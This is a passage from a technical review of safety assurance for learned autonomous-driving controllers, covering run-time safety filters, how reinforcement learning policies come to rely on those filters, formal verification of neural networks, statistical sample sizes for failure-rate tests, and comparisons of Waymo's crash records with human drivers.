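On recorded traffic from three German junctions, the filtered car caused no collisions, while a version without the safety check caused one in 1.4% to 7.2% of test scenarios. But the filtered car reached its goal in only 25% to 30% of scenarios, compared with 44% to 75% without the check. The rule for crossing junctions caused most of this drop. With only the lane rule, the car reached its goal in 55% to 76% of scenarios, but it caused collisions again. The junction rule ignores right of way, so the car has to wait for any vehicle that might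 reach its path. Krasowski and colleagues left out a fourth junction because the filtered car mostly stopped there and could not reach its goal.

### What the guarantees assume

Each of these guarantees is a conditional statement, and the conditions are much the same from one filter to the next.

| Assumption | How studies treated it | How it can fail on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Perception is correct | Krasowski and colleagues used exact positions and speeds, with nothing hidden from view | Overestimating the lead car's speed by 2 m/s makes the RSS gap in the example about 5 metres too short |
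| Other road users stay within stated bounds | *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* assumes that they keep a constant velocity over the prediction horizon | A lead car that hits a stationary lorry stops far faster than its brakes could stop it |
| The vehicle model is accurate | Wang uses a simplified model that merges the wheels on each axle into one | Ice reduces braking below the assumed minimum |
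| The check finishes on time | The junction framework took up to 60 milliseconds per decision on a server processor and a desktop graphics card | The car's computer is slower, or there are more vehicles to check |
| The car starts in a safe state | Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios with an unsafe start | Another driver cuts in and leaves too small a gap |

Krasowski and colleagues also excluded pedestrians and cyclists, so their guarantee covers neither. They say the method would have to include both before it could work in the real world.

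An engineer can check some of the filter's assumptions directly, by measuring stopping distances on a test track and timing the software on the computer that will go into the car. But nobody can list everything that perception might miss, so the assumption about perception needs separate statistical evidence. If a safety case proves the filter correct but takes perception for granted, much of the uncertainty remains unresolved.

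### How much a filter interferes

The junction framework from 2026 gives unusually clear figures for the drawbacks of a strict filter. It uses barrier functions to keep the car away from other vehicles and the road edge. An episode is "frozen" if the car ran out of time because it had stopped or made too little progress. The first three results columns cover ordinary traffic, and the last covers left turns across dense traffic.

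| Version | Reached goal | Frozen | Violation | Violation, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 35.3% |
| Risk-sensitive training, no filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Risk-sensitive training, adaptive filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.9% |

With the fixed filter, the car avoided most violations by hardly moving, but nearly one episode in twenty still ended in a violation. In ordinary traffic, the adaptive filter had about the same violation rate and reached the goal ten times as often. In dense traffic, it reached the goal in 86.3% of episodes, compared with 8.5% for the fixed filter, but had more than twice as many violations.

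The adaptive filter trains five critics and uses their disagreement, together with the spread of returns they predict, as a measure of uncertainty $\sigma$. It then requires

$$\Delta h + \hat w + \delta(\sigma) + \alpha(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\Delta h$ is the predicted change in the margin over one step, $\hat w$ is a learned correction for errors in the model, and $\alpha(h)$ is the usual allowance, which is zero at the edge. The slack $\delta$ is positive when uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, so the filter is looser than the standard rule in most situations and stricter in the most uncertain ones.

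A positive slack also removes the original guarantee, because at the edge of the safe region, where $h = 0$, the condition permits a predicted margin as low as $-\delta$ at the next step. An assessor would therefore have to treat the adaptive filter as a well-tested component rather than one proven safe. The filter also depends on the network's estimate of its own reliability, which may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where the filter matters most.

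Frozen episodes show the effect of interference but not how often the filter interferes. The study's seven performance measures don't include the share of steps on which the filter changed the action. Two filtered cars could have the same collision rate even if one needed a correction every few seconds and the other once a day. An assessor should ask for the number of corrections per hour and their size, separately for each type of road and traffic.

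### How policies learn to lean on a filter

Adding a filter during training prevents crashes while the policy learns, but it changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards a slower car and the filter brakes instead. The car continues safely and receives a good reward. If the algorithm credits that reward to the proposed acceleration rather than to the braking, the policy learns to propose accelerating in that situation.

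When the filter replaces the network's action, recording the action the car carried out gives a more accurate account of cause and effect. But PPO compares how likely the old and new policies are to choose the recorded action, and the network might almost never have chosen the replacement. Simply swapping one action for the other in the record therefore biases the update. Masks avoid this problem by removing unsafe actions before the network chooses, so the car carries out the action the network chose. The training data still don't show what would have happened without the mask.

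Wang tested this reliance by training policies with the filter and then switching it off. The results in the first two columns come from about 900 recorded motorway scenarios, and those in the last column come from simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

| Policy | Collisions | Reached goal | Reached goal, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without a filter | 3.07% | 83.4% | 88.0% |
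| Trained and tested with a filter | 0% | 93.2% | 68.8% |
| Same policy, filter switched off | 29.27% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Trained with a filter and a penalty for corrections, filter on | 0% | 88.1% | 82.4% |
| Same policy, filter switched off | 4.33% | 90.0% | 81.8% |

Without its filter, the policy in the third row crashed almost ten times as often as one that had never had a filter. Similarly, an earlier motorway policy trained with a mask had no collisions with the mask and a 23% collision rate without it.

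The remedy in the last two rows subtracts reward in proportion to how far the filter changes the action. The policy then learns to propose actions that need little correction, which removes most of its reliance on the filter. The penalty lowered the success rate slightly on recorded traffic but raised it considerably in reactive traffic. Zoon tried two other remedies, adding fabricated experiences to the training data and changing the training objective. Both taught the network to avoid proposing actions that a shield would overrule.

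The policy's reliance on the filter matters even if nobody intends to switch the filter off. The filter uses the same sensors as the policy or similar ones, and it may not cover every hazard. If it misses a vehicle ahead, only the policy can brake. An assessor can measure this reliance with little effort by running the same test scenarios in simulation with the filter on and off.

### Combining a policy with a planner

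A developer can use the network's output as a starting point for a conventional planner instead of correcting one action at a time. To replan quickly enough, model predictive control often simplifies the problem around its previous plan and searches only nearby. A planner that began by staying behind a lorry may keep refining that plan and never evaluate overtaking, even if overtaking is better.

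*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* uses a trained policy to give its planner another place to search. At each step, it runs the policy forward in simulation to produce a complete path, simplifies the planning problem around that path and solves it. The planner can choose a different path from the policy's. If the simulation fails, the planner falls back on its previous plan. The policy comes from constrained training with a separate multiplier for each state, as in the method by Ma and colleagues.

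Over 1,000 simulated motorway episodes, the combination hit something or left the road less often than either part alone:

| Controller | Failed episodes, light traffic | Failed episodes, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Model predictive control | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Combination | 21.5% | 35.3% |

In light traffic the combination was also slightly faster than the planner alone. But more than one episode in five still ended in failure, so the combination improves on the planner without guaranteeing safety. The planner's collision limits are soft, which means it can break them for a penalty so that the optimisation always has a solution. Where the planner would break a limit, a strict filter would fall back on an emergency manoeuvre.

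The test traffic was also unusually closely spaced. Vehicles started about 25 metres apart in light traffic and 15 metres apart in dense traffic, and the target speed was 25 m/s. With the braking and response figures from the earlier example, RSS requires 58 metres between two cars at that speed. A filter based on those figures would have classed the starting state of many episodes as unsafe.

The study did not compare computing times, and its simulator was slow at predicting the policy's path. A developer would have to show that the whole calculation finishes on time in the car.

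### Whether the filter makes constrained training unnecessary

If a filter blocks every unsafe action, a developer might reasonably train the network for progress alone. Krasowski argues that penalties and constraints in training provide safety only on average and do not guarantee it in situations that training did not cover. Wang adds that learning is easier when the policy does not have to account for safety, and the filtered policy reached its goal more often on recorded traffic. The lane rule similarly improved the success rate at two of the three Aachen junctions.

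This is a good argument for having a filter but a weaker one for leaving safety out of training. In the junction tests, risk-sensitive training without a filter roughly halved the violation rate of ordinary reinforcement learning, and adding the adaptive filter roughly halved it again. The filter therefore worked well with a policy that was already fairly safe. The training used CVaR on the reward instead of a cost budget, so the tests do not show that training with a budget would help as much.

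A policy that ignores safety also makes the filter act more often, and each correction can create another risk. Hard braking to restore the gap ahead is dangerous if another vehicle is close behind, so Wang's emergency mode has to balance the gap ahead against the gap behind. Passengers are unlikely to accept a car that repeatedly accelerates towards the vehicle in front and then brakes.

The filter does not guard against hazards it does not model. If it checks only for vehicles, it will not stop the car from driving at a pedestrian. Training can cover pedestrians by assigning a cost to close passes, even if nobody has written a reliable worst-case model of how people step into the road. But the policy learns nothing from that cost if the simulator contains no pedestrians.

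A cost budget could therefore limit how often the filter has to act. The developer would set the cost to 1 for each step on which the filter changes the action by more than a stated amount, and require an average of at most, say, five such steps per journey. Wang's penalty already discourages corrections, but its fixed weight does not set an acceptable number of them. The filter's log would provide the count, so an assessor could compare it between simulation and the road. The log would not include hazards that the filter cannot detect, so the developer would also have to report collisions and, as with any cost budget, completed journeys.

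## Proving properties of the trained network

Formal verification tries to prove, before the car drives, that every input in a stated set gives an output in a stated set, whereas a run-time filter checks one action in one situation. A proof covers every input in the set, while even a million random tests can miss the one that fails. The software that searches for the proof, called a verifier, may also find a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds neither, we still don't know whether the network meets the requirement.

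### A network with two neurons

Suppose a very small network controls the brakes in the car-following task. Its inputs are the gap $g$ in metres and the closing speed $v$ in metres per second. Each of its two neurons applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.3g), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1g - 1), \qquad \text{braking} = 2h_1 + h_2.$$

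The controller must brake at 0.9 m/s² or more whenever the gap is 10 to 12 metres and the closing speed is 4 to 5 m/s.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each neuron separately. The smallest value of $h_1$ is 0.4, at $v = 4$ and $g = 12$, and the smallest value of $h_2$ is 0, at $g = 10$. Braking is therefore at least $2 \times 0.4 + 0 = 0.8$, which does not prove the requirement. But this calculation used a gap of 12 metres for $h_1$ and 10 metres for $h_2$, and the gap cannot have both values at once.

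Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping each neuron as a formula in $g$ and $v$. Neither neuron's input is ever negative in this set, so ReLU changes nothing and

$$\text{braking} = 2(v - 0.3g) + (0.1g - 1) = 2v - 0.5g - 1.$$

The smallest value, at $v = 4$ and $g = 12$, is exactly 1.0, so the requirement holds.

If the gap ranges from 8 to 12 metres, the input to $h_2$ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The neuron is then unstable, meaning it is off for some inputs in the set and on for others. A verifier can replace it with a straight line that is never above it, $h_2 \ge \alpha(0.1g - 1)$, for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives a braking bound of 0.8 and a slope of 1 gives 1.0, so good verifiers search for the best slope.

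They can also branch, splitting the problem into easier parts. Below 10 metres, $h_2$ is off and braking is at least 2.0. Above 10 metres, $h_2$ is on and braking is at least 1.0. Branching even lets the interval method succeed on the original set, because splitting the gap range at 11 metres gives bounds of 1.4 and 0.9, which are just enough for the proof.

### Exact solvers and bound propagation

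Exact solvers give every unstable neuron an on/off variable $z$, equal to 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $x$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, four inequalities describe its output $h$ exactly:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge x, \qquad h \le uz, \qquad h \le x - l(1-z).$$

The constraints force the neuron's output $h$ to equal 0 when $z = 0$ and its input $x$ when $z = 1$. The solver searches for values that break the requirement, and if none exist, the requirement holds. Twenty unstable neurons allow about a million on/off patterns, and the number doubles with each additional unstable neuron.

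Bound propagation with branching computes linear bounds first and splits the problem into parts only where the bounds are too loose. A graphics processor can handle many parts at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers in that year's competition worked this way. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 event had 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks.

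The competition's networks vary enormously in size, but the larger ones come with narrow questions:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs each question covers | Time allowed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | One small photo, with each colour value changed by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
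| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | Up to 7.4 million | One view, with camera movements such as 0.01 mm | About 3.5 minutes |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | One photo, with between one pixel and all pixels changed | 20 minutes on average |

Even questions about single photos can be slow to answer. For one 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It left 5% of the questions unanswered overall, and 14% for one of the classifiers. The developers had trained all six specifically to make proofs easier, which can reduce accuracy.

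### Following the car over time

A bound on one braking command does not show that the car avoids a crash. Closed-loop reachability combines the network with a model of the vehicle and repeats these steps:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds.
2. Bound the network's commands over that set.
3. Use the vehicle model to bound the states that could follow.
4. Check that none of them is unsafe, then continue from the new set.

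In the two-neuron example with gaps of 10 to 12 metres, braking lies between 1.0 and 4.0 m/s². If the lead car holds its speed and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, treating speed and braking as unrelated gives a new closing speed between 3.6 and 4.9 m/s. But the network brakes hardest when the closing speed is high. Substituting its braking formula gives a new closing speed of $0.8v + 0.05g + 0.1$, which lies between 3.8 and 4.7 m/s. The true range has therefore narrowed from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s, although the first calculation widened it to 1.3. Over many steps, such errors can grow until the calculated set includes crashes that could never happen. Carrying the formulas through several steps reduces the error but takes more computation.

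*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop competition that includes a standard car-following test. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at about 30 m/s, and the lead car then brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. The verifier CORA took 3.2 seconds to prove that it does.

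Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, introduced a faster verifier, CLIPPER, which applies bound propagation and branching to the network and the vehicle model together. They ran several verifiers on a desktop computer, using versions of the tasks that advance in fixed time steps. In the second task in the table, a simplified car controlled by a 500-neuron network must drive to a target within ten seconds.

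| Verifier | Car-following | Driving to a target |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 0.5 s | 79 s |
| CORA | 60 s | 13 s |
| OvertPoly (exact encoding of the network) | 12 s | 66 minutes |
| OVERTVerify (exact encoding of the network) | 111 s | 4.5 hours |

CORA's car-following time is much longer here partly because the comparison uses a different model and different settings. These proofs also cover only the moments when the model takes a step, which is every 0.1 seconds in the car-following task.

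The car-following result is a real proof about a learned controller, but it covers only mild braking by the lead car, which levels off at about 2 m/s², a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the earlier RSS example. After five seconds the lead car is still travelling at about 23 m/s, so the proof does not show that the car behind could stop safely. The network is also tiny. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests larger controllers for the simplified car, but they have only twice as many neurons as the standard one.

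The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA's result for a spacecraft-docking controller, also trained with reinforcement learning, was inconclusive. Simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of states grew too large for a proof. An inconclusive result is not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

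### Certificates without a time limit

Learned certificates can extend a proof beyond the first few seconds. The developer trains a second network that labels each state as safe or not, and a verifier then checks two conditions over the whole range of states:

- Every state with the label "safe" respects the safety limit.
- From every such state, the controller's next action leads to another state with that label.

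If both conditions hold, a car that starts in a state labelled safe stays within the limit for as long as the vehicle model is accurate. The reasoning resembles that of a barrier-function filter, except that the verifier checks the policy itself, once, in advance. The guarantee depends only on the final check, so unreliable training of the second network does not weaken it.

A Lyapunov certificate serves a related purpose. It is a function whose value falls at every step until the system settles, for example at a chosen following distance.

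The 2026 competition included both kinds, at a very small scale. The safety certificates covered control tasks with two to six state variables, and their networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. On a motorway, a car's own speed and the gap and relative speed of three neighbours already make seven variables. The Lyapunov benchmark replaced the motion of a small drone with a network trained to imitate it. A proof applies to that network, so someone would still have to bound how much it differs from a real drone.

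### Proofs about camera-based driving

A controller that works from camera images is harder to verify because no formula gives the image the camera will produce in each state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied an emergency braking system that must stop the car before it reaches a stationary vehicle. They replaced the camera with an image generator, a network that turns the distance and four random numbers into a picture. They then joined the generator to the controller to form one large network whose inputs a verifier could describe with a few ranges.

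They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Analysing more than three control steps (0.15 seconds of driving) at once became impractical. For one controller, 3,868 cells remained unresolved after the equivalent of 374 hours on a graphics processor. CLIPPER later resolved 1,116 of them, partly with a simple stopping-distance argument that doesn't require analysing the network.

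The same three researchers did better in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), where they combined several kinds of analysis and settled every cell. On a colour version of the task, they settled over 80%. A settled cell may be unsafe, since finding a crash also settles it. For the colour version, they used a smaller image generator whose adjustable inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. This makes the result easier to interpret, because an assessor can check whether the stated lighting range matches the ODD. But Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generated images are faithful.

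This is impressive progress, but on a scene with one stopped vehicle. The vision-language planner that Girgis and colleagues trained has three billion weights, about 22 times as many as VGG-16 and 40,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. It must also handle junctions and moving traffic. Krasowski considers advance verification infeasible for many such tasks, and adds that each update to the policy would require a new proof.

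### Why "no pedestrian is hit" is hard to state

However much computing power is available, a proof needs a property stated precisely in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. "No pedestrian is hit" refers to people and cars, but the network's input is a grid of colour values. Nobody can write down inequalities that pick out exactly the images with a pedestrian ahead, in every posture, coat and kind of weather. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that people can express as a current challenge, alongside scale.

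The usual substitute takes one photo and requires the right answer for every image close to it. These images include noise patterns that no camera would produce, but not the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that shift changes many pixels by far more than 1/255 of their range. One competition benchmark for road-sign recognition used just three photos per network. Proofs for all three would be useful evidence about resistance to small disturbances, but they would cover almost none of the signs a car will encounter.

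Requirements are much easier to write over an object list, which gives the position and speed of everything the car has detected. For example, a requirement could say that if the list contains a pedestrian in the car's path within 20 metres, the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. A verifier can check this for every position and speed in a stated range, but the proof depends on the list being correct.

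The proof can allow for small errors in the list by covering a larger set of inputs. If the measured gap in the two-neuron example can be wrong by a metre either way, the network's input ranges from 9 to 13 metres. The smallest braking then falls from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s², below the required 0.9. Allowing for position error does not cover a pedestrian who is missing from the list, so perception needs its own statistical evidence, as it does with a run-time filter.

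A list of requirements can also omit something important. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the two-neuron network brakes at 0.4 m/s² when the gap is 14 metres and at 1.0 m/s² when it is 20 metres. It brakes harder when the danger is smaller, yet it satisfies the original requirement, which covers only gaps of 10 to 12 metres. Requiring that a smaller gap never lead to weaker braking would expose the fault. Checking this requirement means comparing two runs of the same network, which the competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, makes possible.

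### What an assessor can recheck

A counterexample is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the network on it. Checking a proof requires a record of how the verifier divided the input set and which bound it found for each part. An independent program could then confirm that the parts cover the whole set and that every bound is correct. For the two-neuron network, the formula $2v - 0.5g - 1$ and its smallest value are enough, and an assessor can check them by hand.

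Verifiers have bugs, so it is important to recheck their results. In the 2026 competition's main track, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed verifier 94 times. Vibecheck, which was built mainly with an AI coding assistant, came second and had no recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Until such proofs are common, an assessor can ask for each result to be confirmed with a second, independently written verifier.

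The assessor also needs to check what "verified" means. One competitor, SobolBox, can report that a property holds after a search of sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. Rounding can matter too, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a car's computer rounds every number. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the proof allows for rounding in the car's number format.

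No verifier can establish that the stated inputs and vehicle model match the road, so the developer has to support these assumptions with measurements, as with a filter's assumptions. A proof is still useful when the assumptions sometimes fail, because it can limit the average cost. Suppose a certificate shows that the car is never too close while the assumptions hold. Journeys that meet the assumptions then have zero cost, and any other 1,000-step journey has a cost of at most 1,000. If the assumptions fail on a share $p$ of journeys, the mean cost is at most $1{,}000p$, which is within a budget of 25 if $p$ is no more than 2.5%. The developer has to estimate $p$ from real driving.

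## Testing a stated limit by statistics

Developers must sample journeys to find out how often a proof's assumptions fail or how often a car exceeds its cost budget. Before the sampling starts, the assessor needs a frozen policy, a stated limit and a distribution of scenarios, a rule for how often each kind of road, weather and traffic appears in the test. The number of journeys needed depends on the limit and on the confidence the assessor wants. At 95% confidence, a policy that breaks the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time.

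### Episodes without a failure

Suppose an episode fails if its total cost exceeds 25, so that the failure rate is the violation rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent episodes all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the rate is below $p$, the assessor needs this chance to be at most $1-C$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that a controller's failure rate is below 1%, an assessor needs 299 episodes without a failure. For a small rate $p$, the number needed is about $3/p$, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million episodes. At 100 seconds per episode, 299 episodes take about eight hours of driving and 3 million take about nine and a half years.

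A good policy can fail this test by bad luck. The developer can reduce that risk by running more episodes and allowing a failure or two, provided the developer and the assessor agree on the numbers beforehand. Each row below gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%.

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing, true rate 0.5% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
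| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The episodes must be independent draws from the scenario distribution. If a developer cuts one long motorway journey into 299 pieces, or runs 299 small variations of the same cut-in, the result is weak evidence of how the controller behaves in the rest of the ODD.

### Why an average takes more episodes

A budget on the mean cost is harder to test. Suppose a policy has a true mean of 20 under a budget of 25, the test also measures 20, and an episode can cost anything from 0 to 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true mean is at most

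$$\bar C + 1{,}000\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

where $\bar C$ is the measured mean. Reducing the margin to 5 takes about 60,000 episodes, or 69 days of driving. Even then the policy could easily fail, because the measured mean will often come out slightly above 20.

The number is so large because one episode with a cost of 1,000 adds as much to the total as 50 episodes with a cost of 20. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible costs, so it has to allow for a policy whose cost is 0 in half of all episodes and 1,000 in the other half. Few policies are that erratic. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the measured variance $V$ as well, and its margin is

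$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln 40}{n}} + \frac{7 \times 1{,}000 \times \ln 40}{3(n-1)}.$$

For the earlier policies A (20 unsafe steps in every episode) and B (1,000 in 2% of episodes), and for one in between, the two inequalities compare as follows:

| Policy with a mean cost of 20 | Standard deviation | Episodes, Hoeffding | Episodes, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60,000 | 1,700 |
| In between | 30 | 60,000 | 2,500 |
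| B | 140 | 60,000 | 8,900 |

Policy A still needs 1,700 episodes, although its cost never varies, because the second term allows for rare high-cost episodes that the sample might have missed. The usual textbook method, which treats the measured mean as following a bell curve, has no such term and requires only 97 episodes for a standard deviation of 30. A policy whose cost is 10 in 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest has a true mean of 29.8, which is over budget, but there is a 14% chance that 97 episodes include none of the high-cost ones. The test would then measure a mean of 10 with no variation, and the policy would pass.

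A developer could also shrink the range by ending each test episode once its cost reaches 100. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 600 episodes. The result would apply only to the capped cost, though, in which tailgating for ten seconds counts the same as tailgating for the whole journey.

### Choosing the checkpoint that passed

Training produces many checkpoints, and a developer naturally wants to submit the best one. Suppose 20 checkpoints each fail in exactly 1% of episodes, so none of them has a rate below 1%. Each has a 4.95% chance of getting through 299 episodes without a failure. If the developer tests each on its own episodes, the chance that at least one passes is

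$$1 - (1 - 0.0495)^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The developer can then submit a network with a clean record of 299 episodes, without any dishonesty, and the assessor will see 95% confidence where there is almost none. (If all 20 run on the same scenarios, their results tend to agree and the chance is lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how similar the checkpoints are.)

The easiest remedy is to test on held-out scenarios, which nobody has used for training or for choosing a checkpoint. The developer picks one network by any method and runs only that network on the 299 held-out episodes. A developer who studies the failures, retrains and runs the same set again is using the test as training data, so the assessor should keep the scenarios private and draw new ones for each attempt.

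If the assessor must test all 20 checkpoints, they can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them. Each checkpoint must then pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 episodes per checkpoint and nearly 12,000 in total.

Repeated attempts cause the same problem even with fresh scenarios. A developer who keeps submitting networks with a 1% failure rate has a 22% chance of passing at least one of the first five tests. The developer and assessor can agree in advance on a maximum of five attempts with 459 episodes each, which keeps the total chance of wrongly passing such a network below 5%. The written plan should also say when the developer may discard an episode, for example because the simulator crashed, since it is easy to explain away a failure after seeing it. A pass applies only to the tested network, not to its training method, because violation rates differ widely between training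 runs.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016, a report from the American research organisation RAND) applied the zero-failure formula to miles of road driving. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

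That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so the zero-failure test for them takes only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before putting cars on sale. They added that the human benchmark changes over time, since the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in 19 years.

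The arithmetic has held up well, but people have questioned the assumptions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but those cars would already be in public use, so the evidence would arrive long after the decision to approve them.

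*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the bell curve is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, which involves about 99 deaths, but it matters for a much safer fleet. For a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one, the bell-curve formula gives 177 million miles, over which less than one death is expected. That figure is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles.

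### Crash records from driverless fleets

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But its record is not free of deaths. *Data*, a Tucson.com news report on Waymo's cars in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and died after another car hit him. If deaths count regardless of fault, even one raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a result on deaths alone.

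The evidence is strong for less severe outcomes. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
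|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that a person might report them to police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |

Both comparisons exclude motorways, and both take Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and human crashes from police records in the same areas. These sources are hard to compare because companies must report far smaller bumps than ordinary drivers report. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes with injuries, and raises the human rate by assuming that drivers fail to report 32% of their injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable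 person would have reported it. Because this is subjective, at least two of the three had to agree. This method gives a reasonably narrow 95% confidence interval for the reduction, from 60% to 75%.

The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal for individual cities. For San Francisco, the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. The reduction is large in both comparisons, at 90% and 76% respectively. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human one, but this is based on two crashes. An exact calculation shows that a count of two is compatible with anything from an eighth of the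 human rate to nearly four times it.

Rear-end crashes are the closest match to the car-following task. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers, though this figure is again based on only two crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include other companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers struck other vehicles as often as they were struck. If driverless cars brake abruptly and are hit from behind more often as a result, this ratio makes them look better than they are, although Jang found no sign of this in the data.

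One objection to the fleet figures is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human crashes in the share that cause injury. But airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

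Others object to the comparison with average human drivers because some of them are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics argue that the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data weaken that argument. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones. No such comparison exists yet for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

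The most serious limitation is that only Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that crash rates for other companies therefore cannot be calculated, and IIHS's president considers the federal data too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Using towing to measure severity also overstates how bad the reported crashes were, because fleets tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves even after minor damage. As a result, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other party did.

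Fleet records also cover the whole vehicle, including perception, planning and remote assistance, so an assessor can't use them to check whether a learned controller inside it stays within a budget of 25 unsafe steps.

### Looking for rare failures in simulation

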